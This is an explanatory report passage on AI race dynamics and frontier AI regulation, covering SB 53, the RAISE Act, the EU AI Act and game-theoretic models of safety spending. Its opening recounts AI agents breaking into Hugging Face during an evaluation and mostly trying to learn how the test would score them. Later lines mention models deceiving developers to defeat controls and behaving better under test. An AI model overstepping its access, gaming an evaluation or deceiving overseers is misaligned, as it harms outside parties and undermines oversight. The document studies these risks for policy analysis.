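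METR and the safety research group Redwood published reports the same day. Fortune reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them, and much less to steal the answers. METR states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for such reviews, though OpenAI and other companies give it access to their models and credits to use them.

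Another company's test harmed Hugging Face. The attack didn't depend on any customer misusing a product, so delaying a release would not have prevented it. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it. OpenAI paused some of its training later that summer.

The public found out quickly because the victim was another company with its own reasons to disclose the break-in. If the agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems, only OpenAI could have reported it. Kokotajlo worries about that kind of incident, and the Hugging Face case can't show how often it happens.

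### What California requires

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, other than one that mainly develops or evaluates it. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, so it doesn't have to publish one while only its own staff use the model. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview probably counted as deployment, because partners were using the model to examine their own software.

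Large developers also have duties before deployment. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

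Kwon and Casper identify several weaknesses in the law. Developers must review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively internally", but the law doesn't define "extensively". The office receives a summary without the test data and can't independently check it. Each developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to require new disclosures. A developer could train a model further every day for a month, judge each day's change too small to disclose, and end up with a much more capable system.

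The incident rules require developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But the definition mostly covers events that kill or injure people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a developer's agents broke into another company and did less harm than that, the developer would probably have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to defeat its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not have to be reported.

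The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so it may not cover a model that a laboratory builds for classified work.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's text and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. It shortens the normal deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Large developers must also register with the state and renew every two years, so officials will know which companies to ask, but they still won't have a list of the models each company uses internally. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers cut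 the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The Act leaves "extensively" undefined too, and covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

Lawyers disagree about whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places "on the market", which seems to mean selling them. It also applies to AI systems that a company puts "into service", including for its own use, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) interprets that phrase as referring to internal deployment.

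Pistillo prefers an argument that connects the two. A laboratory usually connects a model to code, tools and computing, which turns it into a system. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, treats a developer's model as on the market once the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The same recital excludes some purely internal processes and models used only for research, development and prototyping before release, so a company could argue that its research assistant is exempt. Kwon and Casper doubt that speeding up work on commercial products would qualify for the Act's separate exemption for scientific research. Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act may not apply if a company uses a model only in California and none of the results reach Europe.

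The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, goes further. Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, treat the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of those risks, and guard against employees or models stealing the weights. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, even if the model never reaches the market. This requirement would fit an attack like the one on Hugging Face better than California's definition does. But signatories have to submit the detailed report on a model's abilities and tests only when they place it on the market. For an internal model, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

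### Employees who report a danger

If regulators can't inspect an internal model, they may have to rely on an employee to tell them about it. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can act on the problem. Large developers must also let those employees report anonymously inside the company, and tell them each month what the company has done in response. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

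SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while using the model for other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but is less useful if no rule has been broken. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill before passing it. The protections also do not cover telling a journalist.

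Kwon and Casper found no comparable protection in the RAISE Act, which leaves employees in New York with the state's general whistleblower law. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. But if the Act does not cover purely internal models, an employee who reports one may be unable to cite a breach.

All these protections would be weakest in the project Kokotajlo describes. If only a few dozen people know what a system can do, there are few potential whistleblowers, and the company can easily guess which of them spoke.

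## How competition affects what a laboratory spends on safety

Even a laboratory that hid nothing would have to decide how long to test an AI model while its rivals kept working. The fourth link of the old argument is that fear of those rivals makes the laboratory test less than it would like. Researchers have studied this mainly with mathematical models, because they can't experimentally vary the number of companies in the AI industry.

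### How a leader chooses its precautions

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out a simple model that later researchers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, a number that represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions do not reduce this risk, because only the first AI counts.

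A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins safely, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. The runner-up would then win, but its AI would be safe with a probability of only about *s* − *D*, so that is its expected payoff from overtaking. If it settles for second place, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It is indifferent between the two when

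*s* − *D* = (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to

*s* = *D*/*e*

The leader chooses this level because it is the safest at which it can still win. If it took more precautions, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. Complete safety is *s* = 1, so *s* stays at 1 whenever the lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, as does *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which extends the model.

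With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 per cent. The runner-up could then overtake by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. But staying in second place is also worth 0.3 (half of 0.6), so it gains nothing by overtaking.

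Halving the enmity therefore makes the leader as careful as doubling its lead would. Extra teams have the opposite effect on average, because they tend to shrink the gap between the best two. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum. With a maximum of 1, their formula gives these average risks of disaster:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
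| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

The risk is lower if a team's skill matters more than how much it skimps on safety. With a maximum capability of 3, two teams with an enmity of 1 face an average risk of 30 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also modelled teams that know less about each other, which changes some of the results.

These percentages are not forecasts. A lead of 0.3 means an advantage big enough to make up for 30 percentage points of safety, and nobody knows how many months or chips that would be for a real laboratory. Some precautions may also take no extra time, or even save time by catching a fault early.

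Companies rarely hate each other enough to think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, but enmity in the model can also represent the money a company loses by coming second. *e* is close to 1 if the first company to build AGI takes the whole market, because second place may then be worth almost nothing, and low if the runner-up can catch up and earn nearly as much. RAND, an American research organisation, says that rivals may wear down an early lead in AGI by investing and imitating, or that the leader may be able to make it permanent. Open-weight developers have so far stayed within months of the leaders, which supports the first view for today's models, but the intelligence explosion that worried Shulman and Armstrong would support the second.

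Sharing the prize would also reduce the pressure. Bova and colleagues consider a "windfall clause", in which companies promise to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If the companies pledge half, and each values those causes as highly as its own success, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5, and the risk in the example falls from 70 to 40 per cent. If they consider a donation 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, perhaps because they dislike the causes, the risk falls only to 52 per cent.

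The contract could be written to take effect only once every competitor has signed, to encourage companies to join. Making the winner pay would be harder, because a company that had just built the most powerful technology in the world might be able to ignore the contract. Rivals who expected that would keep racing.

### Whether more companies make the race more dangerous

In Armstrong's model, a new team changes the race only through its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms also share a limited supply of resources. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance of "doom" but delays AGI.

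If the same resources are spread over more firms, each firm spends a larger fraction of its share on speed. As an invented example, suppose an industry has 12 units of chips and staff. Two firms would have six units each, and if they spent half on speed, each would have three left for safety. Six firms would have two units each, and if they spent three quarters on speed, each would have half a unit left for safety. The industry would then spend nine units on speed instead of six, and the firm that won the race would have spent a sixth as much on safety.

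Competition may change what a laboratory spends on safety because its precautions matter most if it builds advanced AI first, and each new rival makes that less likely. Assuming a fixed supply of resources is reasonable for advanced chips in any one year, since TSMC makes nearly all of them. It is less reasonable for money, because a new company can bring its own investors.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race to achieve AGI even though it has a negative expected value for them. In smaller markets, firms can expect to benefit from achieving it. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Her explanation appears in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

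This example, again with invented numbers, shows how that can happen. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and every firm loses 200 if there is doom. Four firms are already racing, with a 40 per cent chance of doom, so a fifth firm that stays out can expect to lose 80. If it joins and raises the chance of doom to 42 per cent, its expected loss from doom rises to 84, but its one-in-five chance of winning if doom is avoided is worth 11.6. It can then expect to lose 72.4 overall, so it does better by racing. But even a firm that knew it would win could expect to lose 26, and all five would be better off if nobody built AGI.

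*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the related argument that a catastrophe would hurt everyone, so the risk enters every player's payoff and cancels out when they decide when to deploy. Making the catastrophe worse therefore doesn't slow them down. But the risk cancels out completely only if a player's own decision doesn't affect it. In the example above, the fifth firm adds two percentage points to the risk, so it would stay out if it stood to lose more than 580 in a catastrophe.

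The critical size also determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it also lowers the chance that AGI causes doom once it arrives, because firms can do more safety work alongside their work on speed. With many firms, it raises that chance. A government that limited access to chips could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but increase it in a concentrated one. Regulators would need to know which kind they faced, and that presumably depends on how bad doom would be and how much the winner would gain, which nobody can measure well.

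*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each decide how tightly to restrict their own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. In the model, competitors choose looser restrictions than a single developer would. They take the most risk when there are two of them and less as more join, because with many players, loosening the restrictions slightly is less likely to change who wins but adds just as much to the danger.

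Polborn points out that two rivals are more dangerous than three only when the prize is fairly small compared with the catastrophe. Under his condition for a stable outcome, this holds if the most reckless rival would lose more in a catastrophe than it would gain by winning. If it would gain more, three rivals are more dangerous than two.

The most reckless player alone determines the risk, so a player with tighter restrictions would weaken its own position without making anyone safer. All the players therefore end up with the same restrictions, even if most of them are much more afraid of a catastrophe. Polborn's comparison adds rivals without changing the most reckless player's preferences. But in a real industry, a tenth company might care less about the danger than any of the first nine.

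The two models also treat safety differently, since restrictions require no money or staff in Polborn's model, while safety uses up scarce resources in the later one. A frontier laboratory does both kinds of safety work. It uses computing that might otherwise have gone to a new AI model for tests and safety research, and it decides what a finished model may do without human approval. A new competitor could therefore lead the laboratory to reduce one kind of safety work and not the other.

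*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) suggests that spending more on safety may achieve little unless laboratories also slow down. It models three laboratories over the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each laboratory puts half its computing into making its models more capable and 5 per cent into safety research. In the main scenario, this leads to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If every laboratory had to put 25 per cent into safety, the chance would fall only to 53.6 per cent. If they all kept to a slower common pace instead, it would fall to 4.1 per cent.

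Gan took the 75 per cent figure from a judgement by AI Futures Project rather than deriving it from the model. Gan also assumes that half of the original learning needs no dedicated computing and that the other half has diminishing returns, so five times as much safety computing produces only about 1.6 times as much safety knowledge. If extra computing produced more safety knowledge than this, a laboratory could achieve more by spending and would have less need to slow down.

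In Gan's model, adding laboratories makes each one move faster if the total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, the laboratories may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

In Gan's model, laboratories hurry because each wants to win the commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, this eliminates more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the slower common pace. Removing the contest second eliminates less of the gap, and the average of the two orders is 65 per cent. These figures assume a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. When the chance is 25 per cent, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 44 per cent on average.

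These figures are poor evidence about what motivates real laboratories, because Gan set the strength of competition in the model so that its laboratories would race at the assumed speed. They are still some reason to think that audits alone may not slow laboratories down. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that the audits could reduce risk by increasing safety work, but that each laboratory would still gain as much from going faster.

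### When regulation would help

If competitors all cut corners but would all prefer that nobody did, a regulator can help by making them all stop. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) looked for the conditions under which this happens. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most rather than calculate the best one. In their model, unsafe developers work faster than safe ones but may lose all their gains in a setback.

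Suppose the race is short, the prize is large, and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast. The need for regulation then depends on the risk of a setback for a developer that always cuts corners:

- Below 33 per cent, the developers do better if they all cut corners, and regulation would cost them more than it saved.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would do better if they were all safe, but they copy the winners and end up unsafe. Regulation helps here.
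- Above 78 per cent, the risk is enough to make them careful, so regulation is needless.

The lower limit is the risk at which safe and unsafe development bring the same average reward. Unsafe developers that work 1.5 times as fast collect their rewards 1.5 times as quickly, but at this limit one in three loses everything. If they worked twice as fast, regulation would help when the risk of losing everything was between 50 and 83 per cent.

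In long races, developers care more about steady earnings than about a distant prize. Safe strategies then win more easily, especially if the risk is high or a regulator often catches unsafe developers. When the risk is low, Han and colleagues think encouraging developers to take more chances may even be worthwhile.

That advice is hard to apply to AI. Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the developers themselves earn on average, so they leave out harm to everyone else. If a setback could also injure millions of bystanders, regulation would be worthwhile at a much lower risk than 33 per cent. A government would also need to know roughly how large the risk is, and experts disagree too much to place today's laboratories in one of the three ranges.

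### What customers can reward

Competition for customers can make a company more careful, although all these models assume that precautions hold it back. Customers want products that work, and an AI agent that deletes a customer's files is both unsafe and a bad product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is therefore hard to separate from spending on quality, and that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident.

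*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how competition affects safety spending when one company provides a language model and several firms build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can reduce such mistakes by training the model further on its own data, or the provider can do more safety training for everyone.

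Competition generally makes laboratories spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. A laboratory with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from the others. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole has gained none. This is good evidence that competition can encourage safety, at least in theory. It doesn't show that laboratories spend enough, because the level that maximizes their combined profits could be well below what the public would want.

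A frontier laboratory is in the provider's position, where the incentives are weaker. If it makes its model safer, every agency benefits, but the laboratory recovers only part of that benefit through fees. Tsoy therefore finds that the provider may spend too little. In the main version of Tsoy's model, a chatbot's failure also does no direct harm to the provider's reputation, although making the provider liable for accidents leads to similar results. A minimum safety standard raises spending, but a strict one could reduce profits so much that the provider leaves the market.

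Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors and excludes catastrophic risks. Customers can help prevent ordinary errors because they notice wrong answers, offensive replies and leaked data. A bank can test several AI models on its own documents, choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes, and switch suppliers if it gets worse. It can also write its standards into the contract. A laboratory that neglects these problems then loses money to rivals that fix them.

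Buyers are much less likely to notice a fault that almost never appears. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance. After ten years, there is about a 99 per cent chance that neither has caused one. The first model is a hundred times as dangerous, but customers would probably have seen no difference, and they might well choose it if it were slightly cheaper. A model may also behave better during a test than afterwards, in which case even a careful buyer's test would be misleading.

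Internal deployment is even harder to judge from outside. OpenAI's customers could have tested ChatGPT for months without learning that the company's agents might break into Hugging Face during an evaluation. After the attack, they could have punished OpenAI by cancelling their subscriptions, but most had lost nothing and had little reason to cancel.

People may also buy a product despite knowing that it harms others. A criminal who wants help breaking into a hospital's computers will prefer the model that refuses least. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a more familiar example, the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Competition did not stop these algorithms from spreading addictive content that damaged welfare and social cohesion. Advertisers paid for people's attention, so a company that showed less of this content risked losing business to one that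 showed more.

Courts can correct some of this underspending on safety by making a company pay for the harm it does to outsiders. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If it is worth $100 billion, it can lose no more from an accident that does $10 trillion of damage than from one that does $100 billion, so it has little extra financial reason to prevent the larger accident. The victims would also have to prove which model had harmed them, and after a catastrophe there might be no working court to hear the case.

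*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that preventing catastrophes might serve a company's long-term interests, but that start-ups in particular are under intense pressure to increase their revenue quickly. Six weeks of work on a rare danger could reduce a laboratory's sales this quarter, and if the work prevented a disaster, the laboratory might get no credit for it.

Competition can also lead a company to release a product earlier or later, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition*. If the first company to deploy has a large advantage, firms may deploy too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. But a firm may also wait, to learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk itself. A bank choosing between AI suppliers might also wait, which would reduce the reward for being first.

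### How people behave in an artificial race

Models can show what players would do if they followed certain rules, but people may not follow them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people to race each other. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

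In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points in a round against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, while a player who chose Safe earned 1 and 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But a winner could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

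Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. They also expected players' willingness to take risks, measured with a separate set of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

The payoffs may explain the first result. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, each player gets 59 points if both always choose Safe. If one player chooses Unsafe once and the other never does, the first wins the whole prize with a 10 per cent risk of losing it, for an expected 99 points, and the other gets 8.6. So even in the most dangerous group, a player could gain a lot by choosing Unsafe once more than the opponent, and the risk of that extra move was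 much smaller than 90 per cent.

After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, the odds were about 1.8 times as high, though the size of the effect varied with the state of the race. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

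The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the combined estimates suggest that a lead may have made them slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

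Copying an opponent's Unsafe move was often a good strategy. In the nine-round example, a player who matched the opponent's one Unsafe move would restore the tie and could expect about 54 points instead of 8.6. So the experiment supports the idea that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves when the winner takes nearly everything. They might react less strongly if second place were worth more.

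The experiment can't show that competition made people act less safely, because every participant had a competitor. To test that, Fernández Domingos and Han would have needed a comparison group that played alone or had a smaller prize for winning. They also didn't randomly assign players to be ahead or behind. Players usually fell behind by choosing Safe more often than their opponents, so the effect of being behind is hard to separate from the habits that caused it. And since they looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, another experiment would have to confirm them.

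In the game, a winner who had taken too many risks also lost only their own points, and a loser faced no setback. In the models of Armstrong and of Bueno de Mesquita, a disaster hurts everyone, which might make people more careful or make them feel less responsible. Decisions at a real laboratory also involve managers, investors and safety staff, who may disagree and have months to think.

Pham and colleagues repeated the race with AI language models and extended it to up to five players. The effect of adding competitors varied from model to model. Some models could state the rules correctly but were bad at tracking the race or calculating their expected payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence about how people or companies would behave.

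## Whether secrecy makes it harder for rivals to slow down

In the racing experiments, players could see whether their opponent had just taken a risk. Laboratories often can't see what their rivals are doing, because rivals withhold methods and use new models privately before releasing them. Theorists have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether this ignorance makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams tend to take more risk when they know more about capabilities. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) found that hidden progress can keep two firms racing even though both would be better off slowing down together.

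Both findings can be true because they concern different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable a rival is, and each then makes a single decision about safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is still pushing ahead and can respond.

### Knowing how capable a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. As before, enmity is how much a team minds a rival's safe win. A higher maximum capability means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. For two teams, their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

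| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Suppose the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1. If the teams know nothing, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point, but it also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to go below complete safety.

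A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. It would probably lose anyway, so lower safety hurts it only in the few cases where it would have won. A team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, while one with the maximum capability chooses complete safety. The stronger team always wins in this model, so the danger comes from races in which both teams are weak.

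If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Two excellent teams that are nearly level will both cut their precautions, which neither would have done without knowing the other's capability. When capabilities vary widely, close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so this knowledge raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent.

When enmity is lower, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, as the last row shows. Two weak teams that can't see each other's capabilities both take risks, but a team that knows it is well ahead can be careful even if it is weak.

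None of these teams can use its knowledge to influence a rival, because each chooses its safety level only once. A team can't offer to slow down if the other does, or speed up to punish a rival that breaks a promise. Armstrong and colleagues recognised this limit, and warned that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs. Bova and colleagues extended the same model to let firms promise to share profits, and found that firms often have more reason to join such an agreement once they know each other's capabilities.

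### When luck can decide the race

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest capability minus safety always finishes first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, applied the model to two states and let luck play a part. If one state's score is higher by *d*, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6, and 88 per cent if it is 20. Armstrong's model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

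In a simulation with high enmity between states, the effect of knowing a rival's capabilities depended on decisiveness (*m*), which is how much capability, rather than luck, determines who wins the race. States that knew each other's capabilities were safer than states that knew only their own when *m* was below 6, and less safe when it was above 6. If luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners on safety, even against a close rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while a field is new and to rise once researchers know what works. If so, publishing capabilities could reduce the danger early in a race and increase it near the end.

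Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with a Cold War example. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building long-range missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. The researchers think the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by sharing credible information about its forces.

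That explains the start of the build-up better than the rest of it. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after it learned that it was ahead. The Manhattan Project also continued, and kept taking risks, after Germany was clearly losing. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one, but learning that a rival is behind may come too late to stop a programme that already has money, staff and political support.

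Other examples suggest that publicity can start a race. After the Soviet Union openly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States, which had treated its own satellite as a low priority, hurried to launch one within four months. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not respond with programmes of their own. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that the model is right.

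In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it. Each side must be able to tell whether the other has kept its word, so secrecy about what each is doing could ruin a pact that both want.

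### Two firms that can watch each other

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop a dangerous technology at the same speed. Either can stop at any time but can't restart. Each advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk disappears once both have stopped.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both will stop by the point where the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, so it won't fall behind. If the rival is slow to find out, it may pull ahead for a long time. Two firms that expect each other to continue may then both race until there is a disaster, even though each would have stopped if it had been sure the other would follow.

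*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two firms that can slow down, pause and start again. Each chooses a speed between 0 and 1. The safety threshold, the highest level of capability that people know how to handle safely, rises at a fixed speed *g*. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance per year of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. "Pacing" means that the firms advance only as fast as the threshold.

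The simplest case has the same hazard rate *h* however far above the threshold the leader goes. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate *b*. Here are some invented numbers:

- The threshold rises at half of full speed, so *g* = 0.5.
- A firm's own progress raises its profit by 40 per cent a year, so *a* = 0.4.
- Its rival's progress lowers its profit by 30 per cent a year, so *b* = 0.3.

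If two level firms both race, each firm's profit grows by *a* − *b*, or 10 per cent a year, until disaster strikes. If both pace, they progress half as fast, so profit grows by only 5 per cent a year, but there is no danger. Racing therefore brings an extra 5 percentage points of growth in exchange for a hazard of *h*. Both firms do at least as well by pacing if

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) = 0.05 a year

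But this compares two joint choices, and neither firm can make either one alone. If a firm slows down while level with a rival that always races, it loses profit and prevents no danger, because the rival still takes the technology past the threshold. So the firm may keep racing at a hazard of 0.10 even though both firms would be better off if both paced.

A firm with a lead has more influence because, by pacing at the threshold, it keeps the whole industry safe until its rival catches up. Pacing means giving up (1 − *g*)*a*, or 20 percentage points of growth a year, because the rival advances at the same speed whatever the leader does. A leader facing a rival that always races will therefore slow down only if the hazard is above 0.20.

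An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm can improve on by changing only its own. For firms that respond to their current positions, Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges:

- With a hazard below 0.05, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps level firms pacing forever.
- Between 0.05 and 0.20, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm paces if it expects the other to pace, and races if it expects the other to race.
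- Above 0.20, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing whatever happens is not.

So pacing becomes possible at a level of 0.05, but it isn't guaranteed. Between the two limits, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, and a credible announcement or an agreement could make a large difference.

The lowest range of hazards is the most worrying for everyone else. At a hazard of 0.04, both firms race forever because the extra profit is worth the risk to them, even though a disaster within 20 years is more likely than not. The firms consider only the profits they would lose, and they would start pacing at a lower hazard if they also cared about the harm to the public.

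Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because a firm gives up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall from 0.05 and 0.20 to 0.02 and 0.08. But firms that wait too long to slow down may lose their reason to do so, because the threshold will be too far behind them. Suppose the hazard is 0.06 and the firms discount future profits by 30 per cent a year. Two level firms above the threshold would pause only if safety could catch up within about four and a half months. If it would take longer, they would rather keep racing, because during a pause they would still face the danger while their profits stopped growing.

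### How much delay pacing can survive

Pacing works in this model because a firm that speeds up soon faces a rival that does the same. Secrecy weakens that threat by delaying the rival's response. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each new AI model stays hidden inside the firm for a fixed time and affects profits and danger only after its release. A firm that secretly speeds up gains ground throughout that time. When its rival finds out, it races too but can't recover the lost ground.

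With the same invented numbers and discount rate, firms can keep pacing only if the delay is no longer than about:

- 3 months if the hazard is 0.06
- 18 months if the hazard is 0.10
- 46 months if the hazard is 0.15

Below 0.05, pacing can't survive even the shortest delay, and at 0.20 or above it can survive any delay. Secrecy therefore matters most between these values, where pacing depends on the threat of a race. Shorter delays don't guarantee that firms will pace, because both firms could still race whatever the delay.

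METR estimated in early 2026 that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. OpenAI kept GPT-4 private for about six months. At a hazard of 0.06, pacing could hold with a two-month delay but not a six-month one. This only illustrates how a few months could matter, because nobody has measured the real hazard or the other quantities. Lowering the discount rate from 30 to 20 per cent would raise the delay limit at a hazard of 0.10 from 18 months to about 28.

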